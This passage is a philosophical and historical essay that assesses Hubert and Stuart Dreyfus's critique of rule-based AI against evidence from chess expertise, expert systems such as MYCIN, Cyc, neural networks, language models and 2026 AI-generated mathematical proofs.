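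In the revised paper, Dreyfus and Dreyfus warn that courts increasingly trust only calculative rationality. A ballistics expert may have examined thousands of bullets and have no doubt which gun fired this one, but a jury would dismiss him if he said only that. He has to talk about individual marks and general principles, so courts come to prefer witnesses who are good at sounding scientific. But a jury can't see whether an intuition is sound, and if only experts can recognise experts, as in the paramedic story, jurors will struggle to tell which witnesses to trust. The brothers also mention the witness's past record, which is a better way to judge him, because a known error rate on test bullets would give jurors a reason to trust him even if he couldn't explain his conclusion.

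### Rules, recognition and calculation in chess

Stuart Dreyfus ran an experiment with Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, to show that experts can perform without calculating. Kaplan played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own over a series of games. The brothers conclude that he was playing by intuition, because the sums kept his analytical mind fully occupied.

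Gobet and Chassy object that the brothers do not say how much the two players differed in strength, whether Kaplan played differently without the sums, or how the set-up affected his opponent. They cite larger controlled experiments in which a competing mental task made players choose substantially worse moves. But even a perfect version of Kaplan's test would show only that he could play well without conscious calculation. Feigenbaum could accept that, because compiled rules are supposed to run without attention, so the main question would stay open.

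The brothers also cite an estimate that a master can distinguish about 50,000 types of position. Simon used the same figure to support a rival theory. He agreed that strong players recognise good moves instead of working them out, but he thought they did this by recognising chunks, familiar groups of a few pieces that each bring a possible action to mind. A certain pawn structure in front of the king, for example, might suggest sacrificing a bishop. A programmer can write this as "if this pattern, consider that move". So a person who recognises thousands of special cases may still be using something very like rules, though these would be far more numerous and more specific than those a knowledge engineer could hope to get from an interview.

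The brothers replied that a position contains many chunks, which would suggest many moves, and that Simon did not explain how a player picks one. They thought an expert sees the position as a whole that cannot be broken into parts. Gobet and a colleague later wrote a program, CHUMP, that chose moves by tallying votes from the chunks. It could play by recognition alone, but it played poorly because it could not look ahead.

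Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, tested the two theories on 63 players, some among the best in the world. The players saw each position for five seconds, then judged which side was better and by how much. Skill accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in their errors, so strong players grasp a great deal at a glance. Players judged simple positions, with about 16 pieces, more accurately than complex ones, with about 25. The researchers had expected this difference if players build up their view from chunks, and thought the Dreyfus model predicted none. The brothers could reply that crowded positions are harder to match with past experience even when a player sees them whole, so the result favours the chunk theory but doesn't rule out theirs.

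Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, found stronger evidence against the brothers' claim that excellent players can move every five to ten seconds "without any serious degradation in performance". They compared 20 grandmasters in two kinds of tournament, one allowing about three minutes a move and the other 7.5 seconds, and used a chess program to measure how much worse each move was than the best one available. The average loss nearly doubled in the fast games, from 0.20 to 0.38 of a pawn per move, and 18 of the 20 players did worse.

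Vidulich and Tsang also describe an experiment by Moxley and colleagues in which players had five minutes to choose a move while thinking aloud. The stronger players kept the first move they mentioned 73 per cent of the time in easy positions but only 22 per cent of the time in difficult ones, and their final choices were better. Researchers have disagreed about how to interpret Garry Kasparov's results when he played several masters at once and his rating fell from 2750 to 2646. Gobet and Simon considered the drop small, but the philosopher Barbara Montero considered it substantial. The drop would have taken him from first in the world to about sixtieth.

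These findings refute the brothers' statement that an expert normally "does not even think", at least for hard positions in chess. Their idea of deliberative rationality allows for some thought, but mostly about whether one has the right view of the situation, and they say little about working out what happens after a particular move. But calculating ahead does not show that experts use hidden heuristics, since a player can imagine the position three moves later and then judge it by intuition.

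A remaining objection is that experts may follow rules without knowing it. An example from Dreyfus's interview with Shields and colleagues shows why this objection is hard to dismiss. Dreyfus had read that people cannot end a telephone call without saying "OK" at least twice, and he saw at once that this was right. Callers had been conforming to the pattern all their lives without being able to state it. Dreyfus calls this a skill that people just pick up, but a believer in unconscious rules could describe the same behaviour as following a rule.

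In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) concede that the hidden-rules view is "not provably mistaken". They find it implausible because experts respond so quickly and easily, and because neural networks can learn a task without applying any theory of it. They add that Simon himself had turned to remembered cases. None of this is decisive. Nobody knows how fast unconscious inference would be, and Simon's remembered cases are still symbols that a program can manipulate. The brothers also cite results, claiming that expert systems fall short of experts wherever anyone can check.

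### How the programs performed

In 1984, Dreyfus and Dreyfus predicted that no program using rules taken from experts would ever surpass those experts. Their leading example was a checkers program that Arthur Samuel began in 1947. Samuel asked strong players for rules of thumb, such as when to sacrifice a piece, and had the program adjust the weight of each rule by playing against itself. The program learned to beat Samuel. Feigenbaum and McCorduck reported that it was playing championship checkers by 1961, but the brothers quote Samuel as saying only that it could beat any amateur and give better players a good contest. It had beaten a state champion once. According to the 1984 article, the world champion then defeated it in six games by mail, but according to the revision, it was the state champion who did.

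The brothers were also right to correct a story about Prospector, a program that used geologists' rules to locate minerals. The *CBS Evening News* reported that the program had found molybdenum on Mount Tolman in Washington State. Its users had given it information about a known deposit there, and it mapped the undrilled parts more or less correctly. The metal was too deep to be worth mining.

Their best evidence came from Internist-I, a program for general medical diagnosis. In a test on 19 patients with 43 confirmed diagnoses, the program missed 18, clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital missed 15, and a committee of medical experts missed 8. The program was close to the clinicians and well behind the experts, as the brothers would expect.

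MYCIN did better. It recommended drugs for serious infections, at first blood infections and later also meningitis. (The revised paper wrongly describes it as a program for diagnosing blood diseases.) In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave it written summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases. Five specialists on the Stanford faculty and three less senior doctors and trainees prescribed from the same summaries. Eight outside specialists then rated all the prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had received, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

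The judges rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable or better 65 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 55.5 per cent for the Stanford specialists and 30 per cent for a medical student. A majority of judges approved MYCIN's prescription in seven cases out of ten, and no Stanford specialist won a majority in more than five. MYCIN's prescriptions also covered every treatable infection.

The test covered only ten cases, and MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The test also suited a computer, because someone had already examined the patients and written down what mattered, so the specialists couldn't use anything they might have noticed at the bedside. The result shows that a program built on experts' rules could at least equal experts at choosing a treatment from a written record, though not that MYCIN could replace them on a ward. The result was five years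 old when the brothers wrote that such systems had all failed to outperform their human counterparts.

There is less evidence about the performance of DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from mass spectrometer readings. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on knowledge engineering, says that some systems had reached expert-level performance in scientific and medical inference, but this is a knowledge engineer's own assessment. In the revised paper, the brothers call both DENDRAL's and MYCIN's performance impressive within their narrow areas.

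In 1984, chess seemed to support the brothers' view. The international master David Levy had just beaten the computer champion, Cray Blitz, by four games to none, and said that programmers would get further by imitating how human masters think. Programmers mostly ignored this advice and built programs that searched more positions. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, in 1997, and in 2006 a program running on an ordinary personal computer beat his successor, Vladimir Kramnik, by four points to two. In checkers, the program Chinook won a world title open to machines in 1994, when Marion Tinsley withdrew because of illness after six draws. Its designers later proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

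Those victories refute Dreyfus's older claim, which Gobet and Chassy trace to his 1972 book, that programs using heuristic search could not reach expert level in games as complex as chess. They are weaker evidence against the 1984 prediction, because the programs won by examining vastly more positions than a person can, not by applying grandmasters' rules better than grandmasters do. For the same reason, we can learn little from them about how grandmasters think.

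### The argument without the history

The brothers could have written their account of skill without mentioning Socrates. Whether drivers stop using the rules they learned, and whether MYCIN chooses drugs as well as a specialist, are questions for psychologists and doctors. The answers don't depend on whether Socrates asked experts for rules before Feigenbaum did. Without the history, the brothers can still argue that experts rely heavily on recognising familiar situations and that what experts say in interviews is a poor guide to how they work. The history also adds no support to their further claim that no unconscious rules are at work.

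The history mainly serves to make Feigenbaum's belief in hidden rules look like an inherited prejudice. But he had the ordinary reason that people learn many skills by following explicit steps and keep the skills after forgetting the steps. That may be a bad reason, but its resemblance to Plato's doesn't make it worse. The brothers' case against Plato depends on their account of how experts think. If experts do follow rules they cannot state, Plato was closer to the truth about skill than the brothers were.

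## Where AI researchers got their ideas, and whether their results tested rationalism

Dreyfus wrote that AI researchers had taken over rationalist philosophy "without realizing it", but Newell and Simon knew they were drawing on the most recent part of that tradition. They traced their physical symbol system hypothesis to Frege, Whitehead and Russell. Their first program, the Logic Theorist of 1956, proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* using the book's axioms. Simon had also studied logic in Chicago with Rudolf Carnap, a member of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who had read the *Tractatus* closely.

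The evidence of influence is weaker for earlier philosophers. Dreyfus and Dreyfus say that Frege and the others were "of course" heirs to a long rationalist tradition, but that doesn't show that anything from Descartes or Leibniz reached the programmers. The word "heuristic" provides some evidence for an indirect route. Newell took courses at Stanford with the mathematician George Pólya, who revived the term in *How to Solve It* (1945) and credited Descartes and Leibniz there with the most famous attempts at a system of heuristic. This is better evidence than a resemblance between ideas, although Pólya was offering advice on solving problems, not a theory that minds run on rules. Similar evidence for a link to Socrates is hard to find.

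Marvin Minsky is the best example of a researcher who didn't recognise his own assumptions. In 1968 he complained that "the habit of our culture" was to locate intelligence in some separate element such as insight. He thought intelligence depended on a large, well-organised body of knowledge, and guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand elements of knowledge to behave sensibly and a million to be very intelligent. Dreyfus replied in his 1972 book that Minsky was too traditional to see the assumption he shared with the philosophers, that knowledge consists of separate facts. Dreyfus was right that they shared this assumption, but that doesn't show Minsky got it from them. He could have counted facts without inheriting anything from Leibniz, because anyone designing a program to store facts has a reason to count them.

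Philip Agre, who took his doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in 1988, gives Dreyfus some support. He recalled that he had absorbed the field's habits so thoroughly that he could read philosophy only as a specification for a mechanism. "Planning" had an exact meaning inside a program and a very loose one outside it, so his colleagues could describe any orderly behaviour as carrying out a plan. When someone denied that people live by plans, his colleagues took this to mean that people don't think at all. This helps explain how researchers could hold a philosophical position without noticing it.

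But Agre's history differs from Dreyfus's. He says the founders did claim Descartes as a philosophical ancestor, because he was a useful symbol in their fight against behaviourists, who wanted psychology to do without talk of the mind. They took much less notice of Hobbes, who had actually offered a mechanical account of thought. Agre also gives a large role to wartime technology. Engineers could say that a device for aiming guns pursued a goal and anticipated the future, which made such language scientifically respectable.

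### Offices, factories and tables of logarithms

Simon began by studying public administration. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), he asked how officials reach decent decisions without the time or knowledge to find the best one. He answered that they settle for something good enough and rely on routines, while the organisation gives each person a manageable part of the problem. He later called this idea bounded rationality. Hunter Crowther-Heyck's biography *Herbert A. Simon* (2005) connects his computer programs with this earlier work, and Stephanie Dick's "Of Models and Machines" (2015) traces the influence of bounded rationality on the programs' design.

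On this account, the heuristics in Newell and Simon's programs came as much from how offices work as from logic. Before the Logic Theorist ran on a computer, Simon had his wife, their children and some graduate students carry it out by hand, each following a card with one part of the program. He still counts as a rationalist in Dreyfus's sense, because he explained decisions by rules applied to separate pieces of information. But he reached that view partly by attacking the idea of a perfectly rational decision-maker.

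Lorraine Daston's "Enlightenment Calculations" (1994) complicates Dreyfus's history between Leibniz and Babbage. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the production of logarithm tables on the model of Adam Smith's pin factory. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group prepared the work, and dozens of others only added and subtracted. Daston argues that calculation, which Enlightenment philosophers had associated with intelligence, lost its prestige as it became work for people nobody expected to think. Babbage admired de Prony's scheme and wanted a machine to do the adding and subtracting. If Daston is right, calculation looked like drudgery by Babbage's time and later thinkers had to make it a model of intelligence again, so the idea that reasoning is calculation did not pass smoothly from Hobbes to the computer.

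Matteo Pasquinelli goes further in *The Eye of the Master* (2023), arguing that AI imitates the organisation of human labour more than it imitates the mind. His argument works well for Babbage, who wrote a book about factories, but less well for John McCarthy, who started from mathematical logic.

These histories are all compatible with Dreyfus's, since Simon could learn both logic from Carnap and routines from city officials. But they weaken his 1972 suggestion that people from a different culture would probably not have looked to the digital computer as a model for reason. That suggestion makes philosophy the deciding influence. A culture with large offices, factories and automatic gunsights, but no philosophical tradition going back to Plato, might well have come up with the same idea.

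### The commonsense knowledge problem

The brothers' claim that AI had tested rationalism rests mainly on AI's trouble with ordinary knowledge. In their account, researchers avoided this problem for their first twenty years by working on puzzles and then on "microworlds", which were small artificial settings. In one of these, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU moved simulated blocks in response to typed English. From the mid-1970s, researchers tried to give programs the background knowledge that a child uses to follow a story, and progress stalled.

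An example from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel shows the difficulty. Little John looks for his toy box and finds it, and then comes the sentence "The box was in the pen." Readers know that the pen is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Minsky suggested giving the program enough everyday geometry to work this out. Dreyfus answered that the same sentence, whispered in a James Bond film, might well be about a fountain pen. So the program must also identify the situation. To do that, it must pick out the relevant facts, such as what people are wearing, and ignore others, such as the number of insects in the room. But which facts are relevant depends on the situation. If the program uses a wider context to identify the situation, it will need a still wider one to identify that context.

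In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the third edition of his book, Dreyfus (1992) separates three problems: organising everyday knowledge so that a program can draw inferences from it, representing know-how as facts, and finding the knowledge that matters in a particular case. He tests them against Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down everything encyclopedias take for granted. One such fact was that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is there too.

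Dreyfus's best argument against Cyc was about how to find the right knowledge. A program that searches through facts slows down as it gets more of them, while people who know a lot about something find it easier to remember what is relevant. Lenat planned to add knowledge about which knowledge to use, but Dreyfus replied that this would only give the program more facts to search.

Dreyfus's argument about know-how drew on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's account of gifts. In the society Bourdieu described, returning an identical gift at once is an insult, and a good return gift depends on timing and style. Someone who has mastered the practice can invent a new kind of gift that others recognise as right. Dreyfus doubted that anyone could predict such a gift from any list of facts about gifts.

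Dreyfus predicted that the attempt to build general intelligence from such representations would probably be over by the end of the century. Lenat kept working on Cyc until he died in 2023, but Dreyfus was broadly right about the project. Although Cyc accumulated millions of facts and rules and found some commercial uses, it never became able to educate itself by reading, as Lenat had hoped it would.

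### What a failed program can refute

In 1988 the Dreyfus brothers wrote that AI research had put rationalism to "an empirical test, and it had failed". Kenaw (2008) argued more starkly, in *Hubert L. Dreyfus's Critique of Classical AI and its Rationalist Assumptions*, that AI researchers trying to build a thinking machine had inadvertently falsified rationalism in practice, where philosophers had only attacked it in theory. In his view, no computer worked like a human mind because the mind does not depend on formal rules.

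The failure of AI programs does not by itself refute rationalism. If the mind works by rules, a machine with the right rules and enough computing power should think, so a machine that doesn't think may have the wrong rules or too little power. Papert raised the objection about power in 1968, complaining that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from "the puny machines of the first decade". He also accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one method as proof that a problem had no solution.

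In a 1986 draft headed *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy accepted the Dreyfus brothers' account of AI research as roughly correct, but said it left out his 1958 proposal for programs with common sense, which he had always expected to be difficult. He agreed that the commonsense problem remained unsolved, but said that more was needed to prove it unsolvable. Researchers had taken until the late 1970s just to develop formal methods for conclusions that new information can overturn, as when someone assumes that a bird can fly and then learns that it is a penguin.

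After the philosopher Bernard Williams reviewed Dreyfus's 1972 book in The New York Review of Books, Dreyfus admitted in a letter that a catalogue of failures did not prove intelligent machines impossible. In 1992 he repeated that nobody had such a proof and called symbolic AI a "degenerating research program". He took the term from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who used it for a line of research that keeps running into important phenomena it can't handle. Lakatos denied that a single experiment could immediately overthrow a theory, so this verdict is milder than Dreyfus's 1972 talk of a "crucial experiment". The verdict gives researchers a good reason to try something else, but doesn't show that the theory behind their work is false.

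It is even harder to use AI's failure as evidence against the rationalist philosophers, because many of them never predicted a thinking machine. Descartes said that no machine could match human reason, so a machine's failure to do so would have confirmed his prediction. Leibniz thought that some truths required an infinite analysis, which no program could finish. Kenaw describes the supposedly refuted doctrine as the view that the mind reaches certainty by functioning formally. But the rationalists found certainty above all in subjects like mathematics, and a program's failure to understand a children's story is little evidence of how the mind reaches certainty there.

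Williams's deeper objection was that he couldn't tell what Dreyfus meant by a "Platonic" theory, and so couldn't tell what the failure of AI would refute. Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer can simulate even a continuous process if someone describes it precisely enough. He therefore needed to say whether all the theories a computer can simulate are Platonic, or which ones are. If they all are, he was denying that science can explain intelligent behaviour at all, which Williams doubted he wanted to do.

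The failures still count heavily against Minsky's hope that a million or so well-organised facts would be enough, because able researchers tried many kinds of representation over several decades, on much faster machines, and kept running into the same difficulty. They count much less against the idea that people follow an enormous number of rules they can't state. A theory can become so flexible that no result could contradict it, as Agre noticed about "planning".

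### Neural networks and empiricism

Failed programs are relevant only to Newell and Simon's claim that manipulating symbols is enough for intelligence. To refute their other claim, that intelligence requires manipulating symbols, someone had to build an intelligent system that worked without doing so.

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, began taking that approach in the 1950s with the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort patterns from examples. He thought it would be easier to specify a physical system and then study its behaviour than to specify intelligent behaviour and then design a system to produce it. Since the Dreyfus brothers traced such work to neuroscience, their history explains the origins of only one branch of AI.

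Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus think that philosophy helped to suppress neural network research. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could not perform certain tasks efficiently, such as telling whether a figure is in one piece. The proofs didn't cover networks with more layers, but Minsky and Papert suggested that extending the approach would be "sterile", and most researchers gave it up. The brothers point out that Minsky and Papert wanted to dispel a "holistic" misconception. This is their most concrete evidence that a philosophical attitude changed the course of AI. But they admit that prejudice is too simple an explanation, because symbolic programs were easily proving theorems while perceptrons needed a great deal of calculation to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones.

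Rosenblatt acknowledged a philosophical position in his 1958 paper on the perceptron, writing that his theory took "the empiricist, or 'connectionist' position". In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023), Cameron Buckner argues that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, belongs to the empiricist tradition of Locke and Hume.

One of Buckner's examples is Locke's puzzle about how anyone gets the general idea of a triangle from particular triangles of different shapes. In an image-recognition network, some units respond to small features such as edges, and others respond when a feature appears anywhere within a region. After many such layers, the network can respond in the same way to triangles that share few pixels. No programmer has to define a triangle, and the network needs no innate idea of one. Buckner makes a strong case that Locke and today's engineers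 share a problem and a kind of solution. Showing that the engineers got the solution from Locke would require the same sort of evidence that Dreyfus needed for Leibniz.

Buckner's history also challenges the brothers' division between philosophical and non-philosophical AI. In 1972 Dreyfus accused the empiricists of the same mistake as the rationalists, because Hume built experience out of separate impressions. If neural networks derive from Hume's ideas, the branch of AI that succeeded also goes back to a philosopher whom Dreyfus held responsible for the ontological assumption.

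Dreyfus thought trained networks were "bad news for rationalism". A rationalist could always say that a network had discovered the hidden features of its task and so had a theory of it. Dreyfus replied that, if so, networks trained on the same task from different starting points should find the same features. Researchers had looked for this in NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud, and found no consistent features across training runs.

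Later evidence is less favourable to Dreyfus. In "Zoom In" (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues reported that several separately designed image networks had all developed units that detect curves. Shared features like these are the kind of evidence that Dreyfus said a rationalist would need, though they don't amount to a complete theory of vision.

### Language models

The brothers did not expect neural networks to succeed easily. In 1992 Dreyfus wrote that the networks were probably getting a "deserved chance to fail". He told a story about an army network that seemed to have learned to pick out photographs with tanks in them, until its trainers realised that they had photographed the tanks on a sunny day and the empty forest on a cloudy one. The story, which may be a legend, illustrates his concern that any set of examples fits many generalisations. He thought a network would generalise in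 ways people find sensible only if it shared their common sense, which might require human needs and emotions, and something like a human body.

Large language models have overcome much of this difficulty without a body. They learn from huge quantities of text by predicting what comes next, and they easily handle sentences like Bar-Hillel's without needing a programmer to supply a rule about the sizes of boxes. A model starts with the same list of numbers for "pen" wherever the word appears, then changes the list layer by layer based on the surrounding words. Near a child and a toy box, "pen" ends up with different numbers than it would near a bottle of ink.

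This result supports one part of Dreyfus's 1972 argument and refutes another. He said that people use the situation to understand the words and the words to understand the situation, both at once, and that no list of context-free facts could replace this. Language models work much more like that than Cyc does. But he also said that a digital computer would have to work in steps, first fixing the context and then using it to interpret the words, and language models don't do this even though they run on digital computers.

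A defender of Dreyfus could reply that the models get their common sense from the people who wrote the text, all of whom had bodies. Dreyfus made a similar reply in 1992 about Madeleine, a woman who was blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille. She had learned about the world from books that others read to her, but he said that she still had feelings, a body and an imagination. A language model has no body, so it is a much harder case for him than Madeleine.

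### Proofs in 2026

By late 2026 systems that learn from data were also producing major results in mathematics. "The Mathocalypse", an October 2026 post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released on 6 October. The proof implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduced a completely new construction. OpenAI also released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

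Lean checks an argument by its form, without any insight into what the argument is about, as Leibniz hoped and Frege made possible. But a system that had learned from examples found the proof, and nobody had written down rules for inventing new constructions. Frege would have had no objection to this division of labour, since he was interested in how to justify a conclusion, not in how people arrive at one. It fits less well with Newell and Simon's hope of explaining discovery itself by heuristic rules.

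Mathematics is an especially interesting test because rationalism looked strongest there. The Dreyfus brothers granted that Plato's account applied to mathematics, but said that even experts in logic rely on a skilled sense of which operations do similar jobs. The sociologist Collins (1996), in *Embedded or embodied*, accepted many of Dreyfus's predictions but thought he had drawn the line between formal and informal knowledge wrongly. The 2026 proofs give some support to this criticism, because even mathematics, the most formal of subjects, requires a learned ability to find promising ideas as well as rules.

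These successes are better evidence against the physical symbol system hypothesis than the earlier failures were. Newell and Simon had admitted that their main evidence was "negative", namely that nobody had a specific rival explanation of intelligent behaviour. Neural networks now provide one. A language model's abilities come from connection strengths it learned in training, not from symbolic rules a programmer gave it, although a defender of the hypothesis can still point out that the model runs on a digital computer and often writes out its reasoning step by step.

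The existence of a rival to symbolic AI doesn't show that people think the way the networks do. A machine can find a proof by a method that no mathematician uses, just as chess programs beat grandmasters by searching far more positions than they do. So the 2026 results remove Newell and Simon's argument that there was no alternative to symbols, but they leave open whether people follow rules they can't state.
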